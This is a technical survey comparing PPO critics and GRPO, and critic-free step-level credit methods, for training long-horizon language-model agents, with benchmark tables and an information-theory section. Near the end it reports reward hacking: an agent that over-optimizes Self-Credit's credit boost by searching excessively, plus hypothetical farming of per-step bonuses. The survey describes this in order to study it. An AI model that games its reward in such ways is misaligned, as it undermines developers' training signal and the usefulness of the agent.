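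Small differences in λ near 1 can matter. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on reasoning puzzles with up to 8,192 tokens. The lower value keeps about 40% of the weight on the real result at the first token of the longest answers, and it clearly improved the training reward, averaged over two runs. They note that many earlier comparisons jumped from 1 to much lower values such as 0.95 and so could easily have missed this range.

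### How accurate the predictions are

*VinePPO* (2024) tested critics on the steps of mathematical solutions. PPO's critic often misjudged the value of partial solutions and barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps. This is a problem for step-level credit, which depends on such rankings.

VinePPO replaced the critic with restarts. According to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), it runs several new continuations from just before a step and several from just after it, and the difference in average reward is the step's advantage. If 8 of 20 continuations from before step 37 passed and 11 of 20 from after it did, the advantage would be +0.15, although chance alone typically moves that difference by about as much. VinePPO consistently beat PPO on several mathematics tasks, which suggests the critic was at fault. But the test is from 2024 and covers mathematical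 reasoning, so it can't show how good later critics are.

Later work tried to train the critic better. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) dealt with PPO's failures on long written reasoning. According to Qi, Zhou and Lee's *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), the 2025 paper's two main changes are to pretrain the critic before the policy starts to learn and to use separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. Separate values let the critic learn from real outcomes (λ = 1) instead of partly from its own earlier predictions, while the policy still uses a lower λ.

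Qi and colleagues looked for further faults with a deliberately easy test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so any sound method should have scored nearly full marks. The standard critic failed partly because it predicted chances of passing below 0 or above 1. Restricting its predictions to that range stabilized training. Another common step, rescaling the advantages in every batch to a standard size, magnified the remaining noise once the model had learned nearly everything. *EasyPPO* (2026) traced further instability to the handling of attempts that run too long and to uneven noise in the final results the critic learns from.

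Most of this work measures critics by their *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (R − V) / variance of R

Explained variance is 1 for a critic that always predicts the outcome and 0 for one that predicts the same number everywhere. Qi and colleagues found that it can be badly misleading. When they trained the critic on targets that included its own earlier predictions and measured it against those targets, explained variance rose quickly to nearly 1, but training stayed unstable.

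A critic can score well even against real outcomes without being able to tell steps apart. Suppose an agent passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognizes only the task, and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout each attempt, explains 64% of the variance. Because its prediction never changes, at λ = 0 it would give no credit to any step before the last. GRPO's group average provides much the same information.

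Comparing critics across methods is also difficult because each one predicts the outcomes of its own agent. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports higher explained variance than ordinary PPO late in training, but cautions that this doesn't establish that its critic is more accurate, since the agents visited different situations. The comparison also had only one run per model size.

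### Giving the critic the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so developers can give it information that the agent doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information must not depend on the action being evaluated. It can include a reference solution or other attempts at the same task with their rewards, but not the result of the current attempt, which depends on that action.

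Their clearest case is a Sudoku task in which a 4-billion-parameter model fills one cell per turn. An ordinary critic did worse than GRPO's group average because, to judge a half-filled grid, it had to predict whether the grid could still be solved, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A critic that received the solved grid explained more of the variance and led to the highest training rewards of the three methods. Because these runs used λ = 1, the whole improvement came from a less noisy baseline.

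Venkatraman and colleagues also mixed the ordinary critic's prediction with the average reward of the other attempts in the group. The mixture starts as the group average alone and gives the critic more weight as it gets better at predicting outcomes. It beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but did slightly worse than the group average alone on Sudoku. Oddly, the mixture also ended up relying on the critic most on Sudoku. They suspect that the critic, which they had pretrained for only 20 updates, eventually became useful there, but that relying on it too early had already slowed the agent's learning.

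A better-informed critic doesn't always produce a better agent. In one mathematics run, Wei and colleagues compared a critic given the reference answer and solution with one that wasn't. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variance and the other 53%, but near the start of an answer the two were almost identical. Better predictions near the end of an attempt are little help with decisions made near the start. Across batch sizes, the models trained with the two critics differed in accuracy by at most 0.9 points on the validation problems. Qi and colleagues likewise found that giving the critic a grading rubric raised explained variance without improving the model.

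### Critics for agents with many turns

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used critics on longer tasks, allowing coding agents up to 300 turns. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes, so it can't use a group average. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same clipping rule raised it to 27.0%. The difference between the methods is about 14 problems out of 500, which could easily arise by chance in a single evaluation.

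The critic needed a good deal of care. Hou and colleagues pretrained it on more data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze its attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. They also made the calculation skip over tool output, so that the end of one agent message connects directly to the start of the next. On AIME 2025 problems with Python, removing parts of this recipe lowered the score:

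| Method | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3% |
| One critic update per batch instead of two | 95.0% |
| No frozen attention layers | 90.6% |
| Running average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% |

So a trained critic helped a lot when the method made only one attempt per task, but its advantage over GRPO was much smaller. The new clipping rule alone raised GRPO from 84.2% to 93.5%, most of the way to SAO's 97.3%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the variety of problems, since SAO trained on 128 different problems per batch and GRPO on 16, with eight attempts at each. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO for its agent training, so critics are practical at that scale, though this doesn't show how GRPO would have done.

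Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that the critic should judge whole turns rather than tokens. Within a message, each new state adds a single token, but between messages it adds a whole block of tool output, and they think this mixture makes a token-level critic harder to train. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, and every token in the agent's message gets the same advantage. Working in turns also let them settle on a λ of 0.9, while their token-level version had to keep it at 1 because an episode could contain thousands of tokens.

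In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a 7-billion-parameter agent earned an average reward of 3.74 with the turn-level critic and 2.90 with the token-level one, while training with GRPO crashed. The differences were small in the WebShop simulation, where a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72. These rewards don't directly show that the turn-level critic predicted better. The shopping tasks allowed only about ten actions, and a λ of 0.9 would behave very differently over 100 turns.

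*CAPO* (2026) also argues that a mismatch of granularity holds critics back in multi-turn tasks, but Hou and colleagues got better results with a token-level critic than with turn-level ones. After 400 updates, the token-level version reached 89.8% on AIME 2025, and the better of two turn-level versions reached 87.3%. Whether a token-level or turn-level critic works better probably depends on the task. The results may differ because much of the important reasoning in mathematics happens inside a turn, whereas in Sokoban the turn ends in a move on the board.

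### When GRPO catches up

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, but larger batches also reduce noise by averaging over more episodes. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore varied the batch size, the reliance on the critic and the task together in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and number of episodes per batch but estimated advantages differently.

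They describe each method with two numbers. *Alignment*, c, is the cosine between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. The noise scale ν is the one defined earlier. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B, but it can't raise the expected cosine above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 128 episodes, PPO's expected cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.18. With 65,536 episodes, PPO's is near its limit of 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.97. The two are equal at about 5,700 episodes.

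To test this, Wei and colleagues used two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a two-legged figure run). They fixed the episodes at 5, 25 or 200 steps and gave the whole reward at the end. For comparison, they estimated the true gradient at each checkpoint from about two million episodes. GRPO had these noise scales:

| | 5 steps | 25 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
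| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

Longer episodes needed larger batches, but the growth was uneven. When episode length rose eightfold, from 25 to 200 steps, the noise scale only doubled in HalfCheetah and rose by about a fifth in Pendulum. One reason is that the extra steps in these tasks gave the agent more to learn, so the signal grew too. In HalfCheetah, the variance of the plain policy gradient rose almost exactly in proportion to length, as the upper limit for bounded rewards allows, while the squared size of the true gradient doubled between 5 and 200 steps. The exact ratios aren't very reliable, because the measurements come from one training seed per setting and the Pendulum runs used different training batch sizes at different lengths.

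In HalfCheetah, PPO's updates always had lower alignment than GRPO's, and they had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Relying more heavily on the critic reduced alignment more as training went on.

The training results mostly followed the same pattern. PPO led at the smallest batch size in every control setting except the five-step Pendulum, and GRPO led or tied at the largest in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to take the lead when episodes were longer. In Pendulum, it took the lead over PPO with α = 0.1 at 4 episodes per batch for 5 steps, 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps. In HalfCheetah at 200 steps, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead at 65,536 episodes per batch.

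Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores stayed within 0.004 of those for α = 1.5 at every batch size. So in these tasks, PPO could get nearly all of its benefit without using changes in the critic's predictions to credit individual steps.

That result may not carry over to coding agents, because a half-finished program has no running score of the kind the critic received in the control tasks. That score was the reward collected so far, and the final score is a rescaled sum of such rewards, so the critic could subtract the effect of earlier steps very accurately.

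### Terminal agents

In Wei and colleagues' longest language-model tasks, an agent worked from a command line, and hidden tests graded the final state of the computer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 200 updates. Episodes were limited to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and averaged 26 to 30 turns. PPO's critic received the hidden tests and the target state. The scores below are averages over the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. The untrained model scored 18.0.

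| Episodes per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller sizes, and all three methods tied at the largest. Relying more on the critic (α = 0.5) was slightly better at 128 episodes and slightly worse at 512.

The critic saved a lot of computation when batches were small. PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Including pretraining, a single PPO run would need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 episodes per batch, however, GRPO reached the same score with 18–29% less computation than PPO.

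Each of these nine results comes from one training seed. The error estimates, mostly under one point, come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. One small model and 200 updates are also a narrow basis for advice about larger agents. With 128 episodes per batch, GRPO trained on only eight different tasks, with 16 attempts at each, while PPO trained on 128. Gradient measurements in mathematics and HalfCheetah suggest that the group size mattered little, but Wei and colleagues didn't repeat them for terminal agents.

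### Credit, less noise or a larger batch

For step-level credit, λ must be low enough for changes in the critic's predictions to affect the credit each step gets, and those changes must be accurate. VinePPO checked their accuracy directly and found it poor. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report such a check for their long agent tasks. The gain from a slightly lower λ in *Le Critique* is a hint that the changes carried useful information, but the terminal agents did not consistently benefit from relying on them more.

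Noise reduction is the better-supported explanation. It accounts for the Sudoku result and nearly all of PPO's benefit in the control tasks, and it doesn't require the critic to rank individual steps. Developers can also reduce noise by running more episodes. For the terminal agents, 2,048 episodes per batch were enough to make the critic unnecessary. When an episode takes hours or needs expensive software, a critic probably takes fewer resources than a larger batch, and the control results suggest that using larger batches instead will take more resources as tasks get longer.

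Quitting early is easier for a critic to judge than a choice between two edits. An action that ends the episode has no later steps that could affect the reward, so its advantage is R − V for any λ. If the agent quits when it has a 40% chance of passing, an accurate critic gives that step −0.40. If it quits with a 2% chance, the step gets −0.02. GRPO gives both steps −0.58 in a group with two passes out of eight. A critic that can only tell promising situations from hopeless ones could therefore still discourage quitting in the promising ones.

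## Estimating the worth of single steps without a critic

The attempts in a GRPO group often contain some evidence about which steps helped. Several methods try to use this evidence without training a critic. They compare what different attempts did in the same situation, review an attempt after its result is known, or measure how close the model has come to a known correct answer.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same situation

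GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, takes an ordinary GRPO group and looks for situations that occur in more than one attempt. Suppose an ALFWorld agent has to put a clean cup on a shelf, and two of its eight attempts pass. In four attempts, the agent is at some point standing in the kitchen with the dirty cup. In three of those, it goes to the sink, and two of the three pass. In the fourth, it goes to the fridge and fails.

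GiGPO keeps GRPO's advantages, again +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail, and adds a second one, calculated only from the attempts that shared the situation:

step advantage = (result of this attempt − mean result from the same situation) / standard deviation of those results

This leaves out a discount for delay. Two of the four attempts pass, so the extra term is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The baseline is better than GRPO's because it only includes attempts that had got equally far. But the credit for each step still depends on what happened later in its own attempt. The agent that sensibly went to the sink and then failed for another reason gets −1 for that step, the same as the one that went to the fridge.

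GraphGPO (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) merges the attempts into a map in which each situation is a point and each action is an arrow. It scores an action by the length of the shortest known route to the goal from where the action leads, so all three trips to the sink get the same score. But the shortest route may have worked only by luck. GraphGPO rates the sink and the fridge as equal if their shortest routes are the same length, even if the sink leads to success nine times in ten and the fridge only once in ten.

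Both methods need situations to recur. ALFWorld suits them because the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions in a small set of rooms. A coding agent's situation includes every edit so far, so after a few steps hardly any two attempts will match exactly. A step without a match gets no extra term, so the method falls back to GRPO.

Matching similar situations instead of identical ones has had mixed results. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with GiGPO, matching turns by the similarity of the text the agent saw. On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) but scored slightly lower with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1% against 27.7%). On GAIA, a set of research questions, GiGPO scored 13.3% with a small model, against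 34.3% for GRPO. GiGPO should do about as well as GRPO when it finds no matches, so the 21-point gap suggests that it matched the wrong turns or that something else in the training went wrong.

### Looking back from the result

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two probabilities of the same action in the same situation:

hindsight ratio = P(action | situation, attempt passed) / P(action | situation)

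At step 37 of the repair, the agent undid its bad edit. Suppose it does this in 20% of the attempts that reach that point, but in 27.5% of those that go on to pass, a ratio of 1.375. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of passing after the action divided by the chance before it, here 0.55 / 0.40. The ratio therefore contains the same information as the advantage, which is 0.40 × (1.375 − 1) = +0.15.

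Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use this equivalence. They assume that an action in a given situation always leads to the same next situation, and that the chance of passing depends only on the situation and not on how the agent got there. The hindsight ratio is then Φ(next) / Φ(current), where Φ is the chance of passing. They estimate Φ on a map like GraphGPO's. A successful end counts as 1 and a failed end as 0, and any other situation gets 0.95 times the average Φ of the situations that followed it. The credit for a step is

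log Φ(next) − log Φ(current)

with every Φ below 0.01 raised to 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. GraphHCA standardizes this credit among all actions taken from the same situation and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In effect, it is a critic that counts instead of learning.

In the cup example, ignoring the factor of 0.95, Φ is 2/3 after going to the sink and 0 after going to the fridge. The total advantages for that step are:

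| Attempt | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, then pass (two attempts) | +1.73 | +2.73 | +2.31 |
| Sink, then fail | −0.58 | −1.58 | 0.00 |
| Fridge, then fail | −0.58 | −1.58 | −2.31 |

GraphHCA no longer penalizes the unlucky trip to the sink, but its estimates come from very few attempts. If the single fridge attempt had happened to pass, its estimated chance would be 100% and GraphHCA would favour the fridge. Standardizing also discards the size of the difference between estimated chances. When two actions occur equally often, they get +1 and −1 whether their chances differ by 60 percentage points or by one, so a routine choice between equivalent commands can produce as large an update as a critical choice.

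The calculation took about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, compared with 184 seconds for generating the attempts. Averaging over what followed an action also worked better than using only the best route. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum, which is how GraphGPO ranks actions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get the hindsight probability from the model itself. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and calculates how probable each action is with that knowledge. This needs no new text, only another pass over the existing attempts, and took about 8.3% of training time. The credit for a step is

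ratio × 0.95^(steps left) × final reward

with the ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO then standardizes this credit and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

The denominator of HCAPO's ratio is a problem. A true hindsight ratio divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the result. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt. Suppose an agent opens a cupboard with probability 0.9 whether or not it knows the result, while knowing about the success raises the probability of an unusual but useful step from 0.2 to 0.6. The true ratios are 1 and 3. If the attempt's average score is 0.75, HCAPO's ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the routine action gets more credit than the useful one. (This leaves out an exponent that brings the scores closer together without changing their order.)

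HCAPO also can't penalize a mistake in a successful attempt, because it sets negative hindsight credit there to zero. In a failed attempt the final reward is zero, so the formula gives every step the same credit. The method can therefore only single out steps of a successful attempt for extra reinforcement.

Even there, the model scored some of its own steps wrongly. Tan and colleagues found that it rated the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made it possible, such as walking to the right place. When they averaged each step's credit with the next step's, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld rose from 91.4% to 96.9%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

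### Turns that the model cites

In Self-Credit, the agent itself names the decisive turns. It already replaces its history with a summary when the context gets too long, and Yin and colleagues instruct it to end each summary with the numbers of those turns, usually two to five.

An agent could cite anything, so they check its citations against the other 15 attempts in the group. Two searches count as the same action if they returned largely the same documents. Each turn's advantage is then GRPO's advantage multiplied by a weight. If four of the 16 attempts pass, the numbers are:

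| Turn | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| In a pass, cited by at least two passes and no fails | 2.5 | +4.33 |
| In a pass, cited by that pass alone | 1.5 | +2.60 |
| In a pass, cited by passes and fails | 1 | +1.73 |
| In a pass, not cited | 1 | +1.73 |
| In a fail, cited by at least two fails and no passes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training | −0.87 at first |
| In a fail, any other turn | 1 | −0.58 |

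The weights are always positive, so Self-Credit can't change a reward into a penalty either. A bad turn in a passing attempt still gets at least +1.73.

Multiplying only the positive advantages would also bias the update. Suppose the agent makes and cites the same useless search in every attempt. If the search's advantage is multiplied by 1.5 in passes and 1 in fails, its average would be 0.25 × 2.60 − 0.75 × 0.58 = +0.22. The rule for turns cited in both passes and fails returns this average to zero.

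The agent's citations are informative but often wrong. Yin and colleagues compared the turns it cited with the searches that found a document containing the answer. They used F1, a score that falls when the agent cites wrong turns or misses right ones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.7%, while citing every turn would have scored 43.1%.

### Why the credits add up to a fixed total

GraphHCA's raw credit is a change in a score that depends only on the situation. Credits of this kind have a useful property, which is easier to see with plain probabilities than with logarithms. Here is a short version of the repair, in which the score is the agent's chance of passing:

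| Step | Score before | Score after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing test | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Edits the wrong module | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Undoes the edit and reproduces the bug | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Submits a fix, and the tests pass | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Total | | | +0.70 |

The middle scores cancel in the sum, as a critic's predictions do at λ = 1, leaving the last score minus the first, 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the fix had failed, the last step would have received −0.60 and the total would have been −0.30. The basic policy gradient gives these same amounts, +0.70 or −0.30, to every step, whereas this method divides them among the steps.

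This prevents a simple form of cheating. An agent that breaks and repairs the program ten times loses exactly as much credit as it gains. By contrast, a flat bonus of +0.10 per test run would give an agent 6 points for running the same test sixty times.

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping by changes in a state score leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee has several conditions:

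- The score depends only on the state and stays fixed while the agent learns.
- If the task discounts later rewards by γ per step, the bonus must use the same γ, so it is γ × score after − score before.
- Every ending has the same score, usually zero. Scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, as in the example, adds a second copy of the outcome reward. This is harmless for a pass-or-fail task because it ranks the endings in the same order.
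- The algorithm credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, not just the next one.

If an action is credited with its own bonus and all later ones, these add up to the final score minus the score before the action. The score before the action is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it works like a baseline, and even a badly wrong score can't change which policy is best. But if an action is credited with only its own bonus, an inaccurate score can reward the wrong action.

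GraphHCA credits each action with only its own change in score and then standardizes that change, so the guarantee doesn't apply to GraphHCA. The accuracy of its step credit depends on how well it estimates Φ.

### Scoring steps by the model's belief in the answer

If the training program knows the right answer, it can check after each step whether the model has become more confident in it. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, do this for the game of 20 Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word and another model answers them. After each reply, they calculate the probability b that the agent's model gives to the secret word. The credit for turn t is

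ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

If asking whether the word is a kind of fruit raises the probability of "honeycrisp" from 0.001 to 0.01, the credit is log 10, or about 2.3. The only extra computation is one probability calculation per turn.

They tested the signal before training on it. The agent found the word more often when it wrote eight candidate questions per turn and the program chose the one that raised b most. The program has to know the word to make this choice, so it isn't a fair way to play, but the result suggests that increases in b reflect useful questions.

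These credits would also add up to a fixed total, log b at the end minus log b at the start, except that the method, ΔBelief-RL, sets every negative change to zero. Under this rule, the four-step repair would earn +0.90 instead of +0.70, because the bad edit would lose no credit and undoing it would still earn some. An agent that never made the mistake would earn only +0.70.

Auzina and colleagues kept the clipping because training was more stable and more successful with it. To discourage wasted turns, they added a penalty of 0.05 per turn and a larger one for repeated questions. They multiplied the belief credit by 0.1, so the credit for a question exceeds the per-turn penalty if the question raises log b by more than 0.5. ΔBelief ranged from about −22 to 24 before this scaling, so a single question could earn as much as 2.4, more than the 2.0 for finding the word. Training collapsed when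 the multiplier was 0.5 or more.

A coding task would be harder to score this way because there are usually many correct repairs, and a good step may make the reference patch less likely. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge the problem with multiple solutions. The method can't be used on tasks with no known answer.

### How large the gains are, and over what length

The table compares these methods with training on outcomes alone. The baseline for Self-Credit is SUPO, which also summarizes long histories but gives every turn equal credit. Plain GRPO, without summaries, scored 27.7% and 33.3% on the same test.

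| Method and model size | Benchmark | Step limit | Outcome only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphHCA, 1.5B | ALFWorld | 50 | 71.1% | 95.7% |
| GraphHCA, 7B | ALFWorld | 50 | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| HCAPO, 1.5B | ALFWorld | 50 | 72.8% | 87.0% |
| HCAPO, 7B | WebShop | 15 | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| ΔBelief-RL, 1.7B | 20 Questions | 20 | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| ΔBelief-RL, 4B | 20 Questions | 20 | 24.4% | 33.7% |
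| Self-Credit, 8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 32.1% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit, 32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 36.9% | 47.0% |

The ALFWorld, WebShop and BrowseComp-Plus results are averages over three seeds. The 20 Questions scores average eight attempts at each word, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Another table in the paper gives 35.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, GiGPO reached 89.5% and 93.8% on ALFWorld, so comparing attempts from the same situation already provided most of the gain.

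The baselines are less reliable than they appear in the table. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO scores from earlier papers. They list 66.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, but Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO with the same model, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. Such differences are too small to explain HCAPO's gains on ALFWorld, but they may explain its smaller gains on WebShop.

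BrowseComp-Plus has only 83 test questions in this set-up. Self-Credit leads SUPO by about eight questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the small test set, because every run is tested on the same questions.

No baseline used a larger batch than the method it was compared with. HCAPO and its baselines used 128 episodes per update for 150 updates, and Self-Credit and its baselines used 256 for 115 updates on BrowseComp-Plus. Since step credit adds little computation, these comparisons are fair at equal compute, but they don't show how GRPO would perform with more data. With Wei and colleagues' terminal agents, a larger batch was enough for GRPO to match PPO.

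The tasks are also short. On WebShop, agents averaged about 7.8 steps when trained with GRPO and about 5.8 with HCAPO. Some settings would stop working on longer tasks. With GraphHCA's discount factor of 0.95 and floor of 0.01, every situation 90 or more steps from the goal gets the same minimum score. The first ten steps of a 100-step repair would therefore receive no step credit, nor would the first 110 steps of a 200-step one. In HCAPO, the first of 100 steps in a successful attempt gets a factor of about 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from the zero of a failed attempt. Developers could move the discount closer to 1, but the published experiments don't test this on tasks that long.

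Self-Credit provides the best evidence for longer tasks. Its agents averaged 38 to 39 turns, and the comparison with SUPO separates the effect of credit from that of summaries. But search is a favourable case, because the returned documents make turns easy to match. Yin and colleagues note that other tasks would need their own matching rules, and a rule for deciding when two code edits do the same thing would be much harder to write.

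ΔBelief-RL provides some evidence that what an agent learns in short episodes can carry over to longer ones. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with at most 20 questions per episode but could ask up to 50 in testing. Its lead over the outcome-only agent grew from 9 points to 26, so it was still asking useful questions well past the training limit.

### Not learned, or learned more slowly?

The ALFWorld results suggest that outcome rewards can teach the right behaviour. GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.1% to 71.1% with outcome rewards alone. GraphHCA reached GRPO's final level in about a third of the updates, and the only information it used about success was the same passes and fails, together with a record of which situations were identical. The outcomes therefore contained enough information for much better step-level learning than GRPO achieved with them.

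GRPO might still have levelled off at a lower score however long it trained, but these runs stop at 150 updates, which is too early to tell. A run with several times as many episodes would have helped, and it would have been feasible on ALFWorld.

In 20 Questions, too, the outcome-only agent seems able to find nearly as many words as the other agent, but less consistently. With one attempt per word, the outcome-only 4-billion-parameter agent scored 24.4% and the other agent of that size scored 33.7%. When one success in eight attempts was enough, they scored 59.1% and 64.0%.

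On BrowseComp-Plus, the Self-Credit agent searched longer than the outcome-only SUPO agent only when both used the smaller model. With the 32-billion-parameter model, SUPO averaged 40.8 turns and Self-Credit 39.4, but SUPO opened a document containing the answer on only 25% of the questions, against 49% for Self-Credit. So step credit seems to have improved the agent's choice of pages rather than its persistence. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SUPO averaged only 13.4 turns and Self-Credit 37.9, so SUPO may well have been stopping too early. More turns alone wouldn't have fixed this, though. ECHO, a method that gives credit to selected turns in successful attempts, averaged 62.6 turns with the same model and scored the same 32.1% as SUPO.

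A good argument against adding step credit at all is that it gives the agent something to pursue besides the result. The agent can exploit step credit at every step, whereas exploiting an outcome reward requires fooling the final check. The collapse of ΔBelief-RL under a heavier belief reward may be an example, although the two rewards could also have been badly balanced.

When Yin and colleagues removed Self-Credit's extra penalty for turns that only failed attempts cited, the 8-billion-parameter agent learned to search excessively and failed to commit to an answer. They think it was over-optimizing for the credit boost. The agent would have looked very persistent if judged only by how rarely it stopped, but its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below plain GRPO.

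## How much one pass or fail can teach about habits and about single decisions

All the methods described so far start from a final pass or fail. Better credit assignment can make better use of this result, but it can't extract more information about success than the result contains. Although that amount is tiny compared with the length of a long episode, how much the episode can teach an agent depends on what the agent has to learn.

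### At most one bit per episode

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, a pass is a big surprise and carries 6.6 bits by itself, but 99 attempts out of 100 fail, and each fail carries only about 0.014 bits.

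Next-token training does much better by this measure because it shows the model the right answer. If a model has no idea which of 100,000 tokens comes next, seeing the right one gives it about 16.6 bits. Guessing a token and learning only whether the guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. For a one-token answer, the two kinds of feedback are equally informative once the model is right half the time, but the pass rate on a hard new task starts far below that. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, most of the computation happens while each result gives the model almost no information.

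Long episodes spread this information over many tokens. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the amount per token. He took 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt for the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks at the limit of what models could then do, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimated that next-token training provides about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, at least a million times as much as those agent tasks.

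Ord doubts that the comparison settles much. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less from either kind of training. A reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit, although he isn't sure a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

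### How small can the update be?

If outcomes contain so little information, a model shouldn't need to change much to learn from them. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. The *rank* sets how thin they are, and its minimum is 1.

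On two sets of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with rank-1 LoRA did as well as one with all its parameters trained. The larger set had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 addition had 3 million parameters. In supervised training, where every token supplies information, small LoRA additions fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

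This is a fairly weak test of the one-bit limit. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work that found a parameter can store about 2 bits, so the addition could have stored almost 20 times the supposed maximum. The 2-bit figure also lowers Ord's pretraining estimate of 3 bits per token, which he checked by assuming that GPT-4 stores about 30 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the check gives 0.2 bits per token, which is still 200,000 times a millionth of a bit.

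*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used GRPO to train only 13 parameters, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits), in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which was within 5% of the result from full training. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

An update of 208 bits can't store separate lessons about thousands of problems, so it must have changed something that applies to most of them. Its small size may also mean that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Thinking Machines Lab avoided Qwen models in its first experiments because their pretraining data had improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

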